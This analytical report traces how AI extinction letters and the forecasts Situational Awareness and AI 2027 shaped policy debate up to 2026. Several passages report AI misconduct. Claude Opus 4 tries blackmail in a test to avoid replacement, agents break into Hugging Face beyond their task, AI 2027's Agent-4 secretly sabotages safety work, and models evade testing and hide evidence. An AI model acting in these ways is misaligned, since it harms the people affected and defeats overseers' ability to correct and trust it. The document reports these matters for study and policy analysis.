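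The article came up at the White House within a day. At the 30 March briefing (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023), Peter Doocy of Fox News told Jean-Pierre that an expert was predicting that, without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on earth will die". According to Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling*, the room laughed. Jean-Pierre laughed too, and replied that the administration already had a process under way to coordinate federal policy on AI. In Britain, *The Independent* reported the exchange and mentioned the laughter in its headline (Asher, 2023, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*). The attention Yudkowsky received at the White House led to no change in policy.

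### One sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, is 22 words long and holds that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The first two signatories are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but no leader of Meta did. Other signatories include Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives.

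The statement contains no evidence, and its force came from who had signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) adds a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future, and a comparison with the early debate over atomic energy. The organisers said they wanted to make it easier for people to voice such fears about AI and to show how many experts shared them. The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* expressed the hope of moving the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can express without seeming extreme.

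The one-sentence statement is too short to depend on any particular account of how AI might kill people, such as an intelligence explosion. Someone who fears a runaway machine could sign it alongside someone who fears that terrorists will use a chatbot to design a virus. This helped the organisers collect signatures, but it also let politicians agree with the statement without learning which danger to guard against.

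The signatories compared AI risk with other priorities but did not estimate its probability. The headline of the press release went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds like an estimate of its size. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories for *The New York Times* and led with industry leaders warning about technology they were building themselves. This was the most surprising thing about the list and an obvious lead for a reporter, but it made hurried readers likely to miss that the signatories also included many university scientists with no company to promote, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. Critics soon accused the executives of having a commercial motive.

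### What officials did with the letters

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, responded to the pause letter almost immediately, mentioning the call for a pause when it urged governments to apply its own recommendation on the ethics of AI. The Future of Life Institute counted this among the letter's effects. But UNESCO's members had adopted the recommendation in November 2021, so the letter gave the agency an occasion to repeat an existing request.

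The pause letter had a clearer effect in Brussels. In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act published a letter in reply. They thought some of the original was alarmist but agreed with its central message that powerful AI needed political attention, and they asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to call a world summit on it. The members named the pause letter as a reason for writing, which is direct evidence of influence that most claims about these documents lack.

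The message changed when it reached the US Senate. Sam Altman testified to a subcommittee on 16 May alongside the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs. Altman did not correct him. When the pause came up, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. On paper, this was close to what the letter asked for. But the campaign should not be credited with the delay, because Altman had complained in April that the letter lacked technical detail, and he presented the delay as the company's own plan.

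When the subcommittee met again on 25 July, its three witnesses were Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, all of whom had signed the extinction statement. Lawmakers were paying attention to the subject, but Congress passed no law on it that year.

On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the government's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. All three men signed the extinction statement, which came out six days later. In June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. He had heard the warning from them before it was published, so his decision can't be attributed to the statement alone.

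Officials quoted the statement word for word. Von der Leyen read it to the European Parliament in her annual address on 13 September 2023 and proposed an international panel of experts on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel. Sunak read it out in a speech on 26 October, a week before his summit, and added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk. Both leaders used the statement to justify international work on AI, but that does not show that it caused the work. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, long before the statement existed, and Sunak had announced his summit months before he quoted it.

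The summit was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration recognising a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It did not mention extinction or superintelligence. One discussion on the first day was about losing control of advanced AI. Leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, Britain set up an institute to test them, and the governments commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, led by Bengio. He had helped with the pause letter and signed the extinction statement, so at least one important person was involved in both the campaign for the letters and the official work that followed.

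Other measures followed the letters, but there is no good evidence that the letters caused them. The Future of Life Institute had asked for tracking of large pools of computing power and for watermarks on AI-generated material. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report very large training runs and directed officials to write guidance on watermarking. The order overlaps with the institute's requests, but many researchers and companies had been proposing the same things, and the White House had published its own principles for AI in October 2022.

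### How much doom the press printed

People who followed the news in 2023 often remember many stories about AI ending the world. Three studies offer evidence on whether that memory is accurate.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) is the most detailed study. It uses 5,846 English-language articles that mentioned AI, published on 18 of the most visited free news sites in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. A program labelled 49,120 sentences about AI with the kind of situation each described. For example, a sentence in which artists warn against AI-generated pictures counts as a warning, with the artists as speaker and the pictures as topic. This method separates an article that warns about AI from one in which an AI detects a danger, which a count of gloomy words would not do.

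After ChatGPT, coverage rose from an average of 132 articles a month to 842, and its tone became clearly more alarmed. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and warnings became three times as common among the labels. The researchers also read 400 sentences with a danger-related label, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT (35 per cent for one reader, 31 for the other) and about two-thirds of those from afterwards (64 and 67.5 per cent).

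Much of the increase came from fraud and abuse, such as cheating in exams and more convincing scam emails, and extinction was not the main reason for it. Most of the rest came from sentences that mentioned "the dangers of AI" without specifying any. The share of such sentences roughly doubled, to 28 per cent by one count and 30.5 per cent by the other. Some may have been about extinction, but they are too vague to tell. The two-thirds figure applies only to sentences already labelled as describing a danger, which were a small part of all coverage.

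The growth in the number of articles may explain the memory better than the change in tone does. If 37.7 per cent of 132 articles mentioned danger, that is about 50 a month, while 44.8 per cent of 842 is about 377. The proportion rose by less than a fifth, but a regular reader could have seen more than seven times as many articles that mentioned danger. The data end on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so they include the reaction to the pause letter but almost nothing that followed the statement.

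Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, found much more positive press coverage. They gathered 24,827 English-language articles about large language models, published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023, and used a language model to rate the sentiment of each. It rated 66 per cent neutral, 28 per cent positive and about 6 per cent negative. Among the major topics, regulation and security, which made up about 16 per cent of the articles, had the least positive coverage.

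That result is weaker evidence about talk of doom than it seems. Two services that distribute company press releases, PR Newswire and Business Wire, supplied 3,076 of the articles, or about an eighth, and companies seldom sound worried when they announce a product. *The New York Times* supplied only 128. The study also used a ready-made sentiment model that had been trained on Twitter posts and was about 74 per cent accurate on them. Such a model could easily class a calm report that hundreds of scientists feared extinction as neutral. The study does show that about 42 per cent of the articles were mainly about companies' products, ordinary business or schools.

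The Swedish study by Bruinsma and colleagues is the only one of the three that separates distant risks from near ones. They searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 pieces that were really about AI. Three academics divided these up and classed 31 as mainly about short-term risk, such as biased facial recognition, 11 as about long-term or existential risk, and 32 as not mainly about risk at all. After ChatGPT appeared, articles on short-term risk increased much more than those on long-term risk. Politicians wrote 14 of the pieces, but neither they nor computer scientists wrote any on long-term risk. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists wrote most of the long-term pieces, and one person wrote all four of the mathematicians' contributions.

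The study covered only 74 opinion articles from one country, so it can't represent the world's press. One of the researchers had also co-written an article in the sample arguing that scare stories about AI hide the real problems, though a colleague classified that one. Even so, the study fits with Ryazanov and colleagues' finding that fraud and abuse drove much of the alarm. The press covered AI heavily in 2023 and was more worried about it than before, but only a minority of the coverage was about extinction. Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, read selected British articles on existential risk closely to see whose views they favoured, but did not measure how common such articles were.

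The letters did not mention the singularity, but press coverage did. In June 2023, Axios' *The singularity is here, again* reported that believers usually meant the point where AI becomes "self-improving and more powerful than humankind", and that some of them expected extinction to follow. The article rated the threat "Minimal" and advised scepticism. Readers may still have concluded that the extinction warnings depended on a self-improving machine, which the signatories had never claimed.

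### The Carnegie essay and the case for preparing

On 14 September 2023, the day after von der Leyen's speech, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued that leaders did not realise how many doubtful assumptions lay behind talk of superintelligence. AI had improved because companies used more data and computing power, but good text might run out and investors might tire of the cost. Existing systems invented facts and performed poorly in unfamiliar situations. Many computer scientists thought a reliable machine would need new methods, which might never arrive.

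This part of the essay now looks wrong. Investors put far more money into AI, and by 2026 AI agents were finishing long programming and research tasks without help. But O'Shaughnessy's policy advice doesn't depend on his forecast. Governments have limited time and political capital even if superintelligence is coming, and he wanted leaders to ask what their concern about it was keeping them from doing.

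O'Shaughnessy's main worry was that it would draw effort away from existing problems. The voluntary commitments that AI companies had recently made to the White House applied only to future models more powerful than any on the market. Altman had likewise told the Senate that his proposed licences were "not for what these models are capable of today", and had dismissed questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy also feared that belief in an imminent superintelligence would make expensive policies seem reasonable, such as harsher restrictions on selling chips to China, or licences that only large companies could afford. And if governments treated AI as a national security issue, they would discuss it in closed meetings, without the civil-society groups that knew most about its effects on ordinary people.

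The events of the next two months support him in part. More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained that the Bletchley summit had shut out the people AI affected most. But Biden's executive order dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as the most powerful models, so in that case the distant risk had not kept policymakers from addressing the near ones. Researchers have since tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

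Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had given the other side's answer in the center's press release in May. He said that pandemics were not on the public's mind before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to build institutions so that AI would not catch people off guard. He wanted governments to deal with misuse and misinformation at the same time. The Future of Life Institute made a similar argument. It admitted that it might be wrong about how soon general AI would come, but said the consequences would be profound if it was right.

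O'Shaughnessy's own comparison supports their case. He likened the uncertainty about superintelligence to the uncertainty about whether China will invade Taiwan, which no one can settle in advance either. Governments still gather intelligence, make plans and spend money on defences, because an invasion would be terrible and preparing after it began would be too late. O'Shaughnessy would probably reply, correctly, that officials are far better at judging military threats than claims about AI, but that is a reason to build up some expertise.

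But uncertainty alone is a much better reason for modest precautions than for drastic ones. Testing models before release is a small burden and is useful even if superintelligence never arrives, since the same tests can find more ordinary dangers. A six-month pause is a larger burden. Bombing a data centre could start a war, and only someone very confident of catastrophe could think it worthwhile.

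### The call for a prohibition

In a new statement in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went further than a pause and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement on 22 October.

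AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories at the launch. The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 by that evening, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon reported over 50,000. The total has since passed 134,000. These numbers are hard to compare with those from 2023 because the organisers of the extinction statement sought experts and public figures and checked each signatory's identity, whereas the institute invited everyone to sign.

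The range of signatories was new. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell beside Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. A former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex also signed. The announcement names none of the three company chiefs who had signed the extinction statement. They had called the danger a priority, but this statement asked governments to forbid something their companies were trying to build.

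According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the institute's introduction to the statement cited as evidence the companies' own goal of building, within a decade, systems that outdo people at nearly every mental task. It also listed possible harms, from economic upheaval to extinction. The argument again requires no feedback loop, only that companies say they intend to build superintelligence and that nobody knows how to control it.

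The institute also released a poll of Americans in which 64 per cent agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the existing state of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used the second figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show that, because the 95 per cent includes people who want a few more rules or have no opinion, and they don't necessarily object to the race. The 64 per cent figure is closer to what the statement asks for, and it is still a clear majority.

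The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. One of them wrote in Asia Times that the statement was a short and unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the 2023 call for a temporary pause. Russell said in the institute's announcement that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement allows both readings because it doesn't say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would be enough. If the conditions are easy to meet, Russell is right and the prohibition resembles the approval process for a new drug, but if companies can never meet them, it is a permanent ban. No government has adopted the prohibition.

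## Two forecasts read in Washington: Situational Awareness and AI 2027

The open letters warned about AI without relying on an intelligence explosion, but two forecasts that people in Washington read in 2024 and 2025 centred on one and gave dates for it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, published the scenario *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025. In both, companies automate AI research, and the automated researchers produce superintelligence within about a year.

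### Counting orders of magnitude

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says the company fired him for asking outside experts about a safety document, which it regarded as a leak. He launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay, so he had a financial interest in the subject.

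Aschenbrenner's first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), argues that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". His method is to count orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power used to train leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of roughly 3.2. Better algorithms added about the same again, because they get the same result from fewer calculations. Together they multiplied "effective compute" by ten each year, or by 10,000 over four years. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", or letting a model use more of what it has already learned, for example by working in steps or using software tools.

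Situational Awareness uses growth in effective compute to forecast what AI will be able to do. It estimates that models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. It forecasts that a similar increase in effective compute will bring a similar jump by 2027, which would produce AI able to do the work of an AI researcher.

The first half of this argument uses trends that anyone can check, while the second half, which is much weaker, relies on an analogy. GPT-4 knew more than any high-school student but could not have finished a week-long school project alone, so its abilities did not match those of any single age. Kannegieter (2024) argued on the legal and security site Lawfare that the claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024)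 warned readers about "lots of speculation and projection" but recommended the essay as a guide to what people in Silicon Valley were saying to one another.

The next chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), opens by quoting I. J. Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine and, like Kurzweil's book, ends the quotation just before Good's condition that the machine be docile. Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, soon at ten or more times human speed. A leading laboratory had a few hundred researchers when he wrote. He assumes that about a million times more research effort would make algorithms improve only ten times faster, because the automated researchers would have to share the chips for their experiments. He expects human researchers to improve algorithms by half an order of magnitude a year, so automated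 researchers would achieve five orders of magnitude in a year, about a decade of progress at the human rate.

Aschenbrenner takes the shortage of chips seriously, but replies that automated researchers would waste fewer of them because they could avoid bugs and learn to predict which experiments would fail. He also allows that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, which would delay the tenfold speed-up until 2028 and superintelligence until the end of the decade. He found an objection from a friend, James Bradbury, especially compelling. Bradbury asked why the tens of thousands of academics who already study machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading laboratories. Part of the reason must be that academics can't see the laboratories' unpublished methods. Another part is that they lack chips, which supports Bradbury's objection.

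Aschenbrenner's assumption of a tenfold speed-up also fits a single burst of progress better than a runaway loop. In the growth model discussed earlier, if a millionfold rise in effort brings only a tenfold rise in speed, the return to research effort, l, is about one-sixth. Progress would speed up sharply and then slow down, unless ideas barely got harder to find. Aschenbrenner calls the tenfold figure conservative and thinks the evidence favours acceleration, but he concedes that the one-time boost could not sustain itself forever. A burst is enough for his political argument, since five orders of magnitude of progress in a year would leave any government very little time.

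### From The Project to the Commission's recommendation

In *IV. The Project* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compares the situation to February 2020, when few officials took COVID-19 seriously, and to the early atomic bomb programme, when the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research. In both cases the government moved late and then very fast. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The companies might formally remain private, with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's.

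Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, not normative, but the chapter also argues at length that the project is necessary. A reader in government would therefore have come away with a recommendation as well as a forecast. He writes that companies can't protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should have sole command of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He also doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up with an intelligence explosion, and he ends up calling the project the only sane option.

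On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, similarly recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project that would race to acquire AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating.

The order of events makes it plausible that Aschenbrenner's essay influenced the Commission, but doesn't prove it. The essay came out in June, Ivanka Trump recommended it on the social network X in September, and the Commission reported in November. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, cites all three together. This shows that people who followed the subject saw them as related, but not that the commissioners took the idea from Aschenbrenner. They could have thought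 of it themselves, since the Manhattan Project was an obvious comparison for anyone who wanted a large state programme.

Aschenbrenner wanted the government involved partly because he did not trust companies to handle a technology that might escape control. The Commission's recommendation offered those companies money and supplies, and did not mention controlling what they built. If the commissioners did borrow from him, they adopted his idea of a race but left out much of his reason for wanting the government in charge of it.

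Some people who shared Aschenbrenner's belief in superintelligence opposed a state race towards it. *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI* (Nusca, 2025) reports that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had argued against such a programme. They feared that China would sabotage an American project rather than let it succeed. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* questions the analogy with the Manhattan Project by asking which hard step the United States could stop China from reproducing. Software built around a model to make it more capable is a poor candidate, because the author's start-up produced some in a few months with a few engineers.

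The recommendation brought policy attention to the idea of a race to AGI by putting it in an official document. But Congress did not create the programme, and private companies still ran the leading American projects in December 2026.

### *AI 2027* month by month

Kokotajlo wrote the second forecast, *AI 2027* (2025), with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who made the text more readable. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Kokotajlo and his coauthors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote a month-by-month story, rather than multiplying trends together as Aschenbrenner had, because they thought readers could check concrete predictions later.

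OpenBrain decides early to build AI that is good at AI research. The table gives the resulting speed of algorithmic progress relative to what the company would manage without AI.

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain has | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a coding assistant that needs careful management | 1.5 times as fast |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, nearly as good as the best research engineers | 3 times |
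| March 2027 | Agent-3, a coder better than any person | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 copies that do most of the research | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any person | 50 times |

A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. The figure allows for the time experiments take. In March 2027, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed, yet research goes only four times as fast, because chips and good judgement about what to try are still scarce. The multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, which AI 2027 counts as about half of AI progress, so when algorithms improve ten times as fast in June, AI as a whole improves about five times as fast.

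In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2, and both governments fear falling behind. OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-4 does better on some alignment work when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been using some of its ability to secretly sabotage the work. Other tests suggest that it often thinks about deceiving its makers. In October 2027 somebody leaks the team's memo to the press, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is two months behind.

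The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on, the AI gains the trust of the government and the army, and after building enough robots it kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the Americans pool their chips, bring in outside researchers and return to a system whose reasoning people can read. Humans survive, but the small committee that controls the superintelligence has enormous power over them. AI 2027 says the race ending was written first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. It states a preference for the slowdown, but does not recommend many of the choices in either ending.

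Kokotajlo and Lifland write in *AI 2027* that "much of this is guesswork", and the scenario describes its forecasts up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the later ones. Progress from an AI research engineer to an AI better than everyone at everything takes about a year in the story, but the text allows that it could go five times faster or slower, or anywhere from ten weeks to five years. The title gives only 2027, which they considered the single most likely year for an explosion, though not the date by which they thought one more likely than not. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, that his co-authors' medians ranged into the early 2030s, and that readers might treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

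### Vance on pausing

In an interview published in May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027, the paper by Douthat's earlier guest Kokotajlo. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, which might leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. He also said that the government was poorly equipped to give moral leadership on AI and that he hoped the Pope would provide some.

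This is unusually direct evidence that a forecast reached a senior official, but weak evidence that it changed his mind. Vance had argued against heavy AI regulation at a summit in Paris that February, before the scenario came out. He also worried about China, which is the reason OpenBrain's committee gives for carrying on in the race ending. *AI 2027* presents that ending as a warning about where the reasoning leads, but someone who already feared losing to China could find plenty in the story to confirm the fear. The White House also framed AI as a race in July, when it titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*.

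### The hearing of 25 June 2025

Five weeks after the interview, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party discussed superintelligence at length. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), mentions neither forecast by name. Some of the language overlaps with theirs, but that is weak evidence that the forecasts influenced the discussion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told members that "a country of geniuses in a data center" might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. Almost the same phrase appears in *AI 2027*, but it came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

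Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from the film *The Matrix*. He said it showed the last of humankind fighting an AI army that had escaped human control, and that this army was a form of AGI. He then said China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, which would "inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". He had moved from the film's uncontrolled machines to a threat controlled by Beijing. Building AGI before China does might protect Americans from a Chinese machine, but it could also lead someone to build a machine that nobody controls sooner.

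Krishnamoorthi also addressed the first danger, saying that nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, before knowing it was safe. He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who had co-founded Gladstone AI and now represented the AI Policy Network, told members that the United States was in two separate races. The first was with China, for commercial, military and political advantage. He described the second, towards superintelligence, as "humanity against time", because leading scientists feared that people could lose control of such systems. He asked for a classified programme to test for that risk, and proposed a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable AI seemed close.

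But Beall blurred his own distinction almost immediately. He said the world could face a crisis if any nation developed superintelligence, "particularly a hostile nation like the PRC", and warned about such systems falling into the wrong hands. Clark similarly used evidence about loss of control in American models to draw a lesson about Chinese ones. He described a test in which his company's model, Claude Opus 4, sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced, and said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly. He concluded that this was manageable in the United States but not in China.

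Most members who discussed the subject treated it as a single race between countries. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, called for the urgency of the Manhattan Project and said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. Clark answered that the comparison was partly wrong, since private companies already led the field, though he agreed that America needed the chips and energy. Zach Nunn, a Republican, called AI the Manhattan Project of his generation. Dusty Johnson, another Republican, said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, then asked whether too much attention to safety would make America lose the race.

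Nathaniel Moran came closest to discussing an intelligence explosion. He said he understood that AI would soon do its own research and development, sometimes in ways people could not control. He asked how America could harness this while denying it to China, and which red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall answered that the danger starts when an AI can build its own successors, whoever made it. Moran agreed that this was a critical red line and concluded, "We have to win this race," although an American company that won it would have crossed that line first.

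Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an AI and so create an independent power that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time had run out, so she requested written answers.

The committee exists to study competition with China, so its members had good reason to ask about it, and other committees might have heard the same witnesses differently. Still, the members' bills show that it was easier to legislate about foreign rivals than about AI safety. Two bills were ready, one to stop smuggling of advanced chips by tracking them and one to bar federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models, while Krishnamoorthi was still working on the safety bill.

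### The critics and the moving date

That same month, a physicist who writes online as titotal published the most detailed criticism of the model behind *AI 2027*. The model extrapolated METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. That length had lately doubled about every four months, and one version of the model assumed that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the last. The table shows how this assumption affects a forecast that starts from an AI that can complete one-hour tasks.

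| Task length that the AI must reach | If every doubling takes 4 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| A month of work | 30 months | 22 months |
| A year of work | 44 months | 27 months |
| A century of work | 70 months | 34 months |
| Unlimited | Never | 40 months |

In the right-hand column, raising the requirement for the AI from a month of work to a century adds only a year, because the curve becomes infinite after 40 months regardless of the requirement. The assumption of ever-faster doubling therefore determines the date, and the data from before 2025 were too few to establish that assumption.

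AI 2027 had a reasonable argument for the assumption. Someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a ten-year one, so the later doublings might well come more easily. METR's trend had also already sped up. These points support some acceleration, but not specifically 10 per cent. The critic also found that a curve in a published graph did not come from the model. AI 2027 acknowledged a mistake and replaced the curve in December 2025.

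Other reviewers concentrated on the superhuman coder, which Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, treats as the first step the scenario requires. Lifland told Lawfare's podcast that he and his colleagues only hypothesised that such a coder would make research significantly more productive. Their figure of a fourfold gain by March 2027 is fairly modest given the size of the workforce they imagine. The rise from 4 times to 50 times over the next six months is much harder to defend, since it requires AI to acquire good research judgement very quickly.

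*AI 2027* pushed back its median forecast for the superhuman coder by a year and a half in July 2025. In November, its authors added a note at the top of the page saying they did not know when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had been only their most likely year. Around the end of the year, they published a new model that put fully automated coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. *The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity.

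The headline was right about the direction of the change, but it made the delay look longer than it was. Readers could easily compare the new median with the year in the title of AI 2027, which had never been a median. The headline also tied the date to humanity's destruction, although the group had mainly re-estimated when AI would be able to do certain kinds of work. The scenario's two endings, race and slowdown, start from the same date.

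### Kokotajlo before the Senate

Kokotajlo had moved his dates earlier again by 30 September 2026, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican. The hearing followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents entered without permission the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Sam Altman had declined an invitation to appear, and that senators were split over whether slowing AI would hand China the lead.

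In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told senators that AI already wrote almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both were starting to train AI to do the whole research process. He guessed they had about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. That estimate was for automating research, not for superintelligence or extinction.

About a thousand agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and he expected such an automated laboratory to run groups hundreds of times larger. People now manage AI much as they would manage employees, but he expected them to become more like a board of directors, relying on explanations that the AI had written. They would also find it harder to notice when something was wrong, because models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they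 are doing, and they are getting good enough at hacking to hide the evidence.

Kokotajlo asked for much more openness from the companies, since OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had allowed it six days on the premises. He also asked for a limit on the race itself. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to about 10 per cent. Outsiders could tell whether the limit was working, because progress towards automated research would slow down.

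Hawley himself argued that a company should pay for damage its AI causes, and he was preparing a bill to make companies liable. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) noted that his call for new rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. A liability law would make companies more careful with their agents whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming, while Kokotajlo's second proposal makes sense mainly to someone who thinks one might be.

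The press gave more prominence to his moving the forecast later than to his moving it earlier again. In April 2025 his median for the intelligence explosion was 2028. Eighteen months later, after both revisions, he gave even odds of automated research by the end of 2028. The milestones are not identical, but his view had changed far less than the January headline alone would suggest.

### The forecasts in December 2026

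By December 2026 the early part of the AI 2027 scenario had held up well. The clumsy agents of 2025 had developed, roughly on the scenario's schedule, into systems that did much of the coding at leading laboratories. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander predicted that people would become frightened of AI hacking before they became frightened of AI-enabled biological weapons, and the Senate's hearing on rogue agents was about hacking.

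The research multiplier is harder to check. In the scenario, OpenBrain's algorithms improve at twice the normal speed in late 2026 and three times in January 2027. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress sped up 1.9-fold and that about 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI, which implies that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That figure covers all progress, but the scenario's multiplier covers only algorithms, which make up half. If computing power grew at its usual rate, algorithms would have had to improve about 2.4 times as fast to produce that overall figure, slightly ahead of the scenario. But the same conversion applied to METR's full range, from 1.1 to 2.9, gives multipliers from about 1.2 to 4. The lowest would put Anthropic behind the scenario's early 2026, and the highest would put it in March 2027. Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration in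 October. That fits the scenario, in which the leader's rivals are three to nine months behind, but it would also fit if AI speeds up research less than METR thinks.

Events have differed from other parts of the scenario. In it, Beijing begins to nationalise Chinese AI research in mid-2026, but there is no public evidence that this has happened. OpenBrain's models cause no very alarming incidents outside the laboratory in this period, and the first model to work against its makers does so secretly, in September 2027. The attack on Hugging Face came fourteen months earlier than that and soon became public. Kokotajlo told the Senate that the agents knew they were going beyond their task. The attack is evidence that AI can ignore its instructions, but not that it has long-term plans like Agent-4's.

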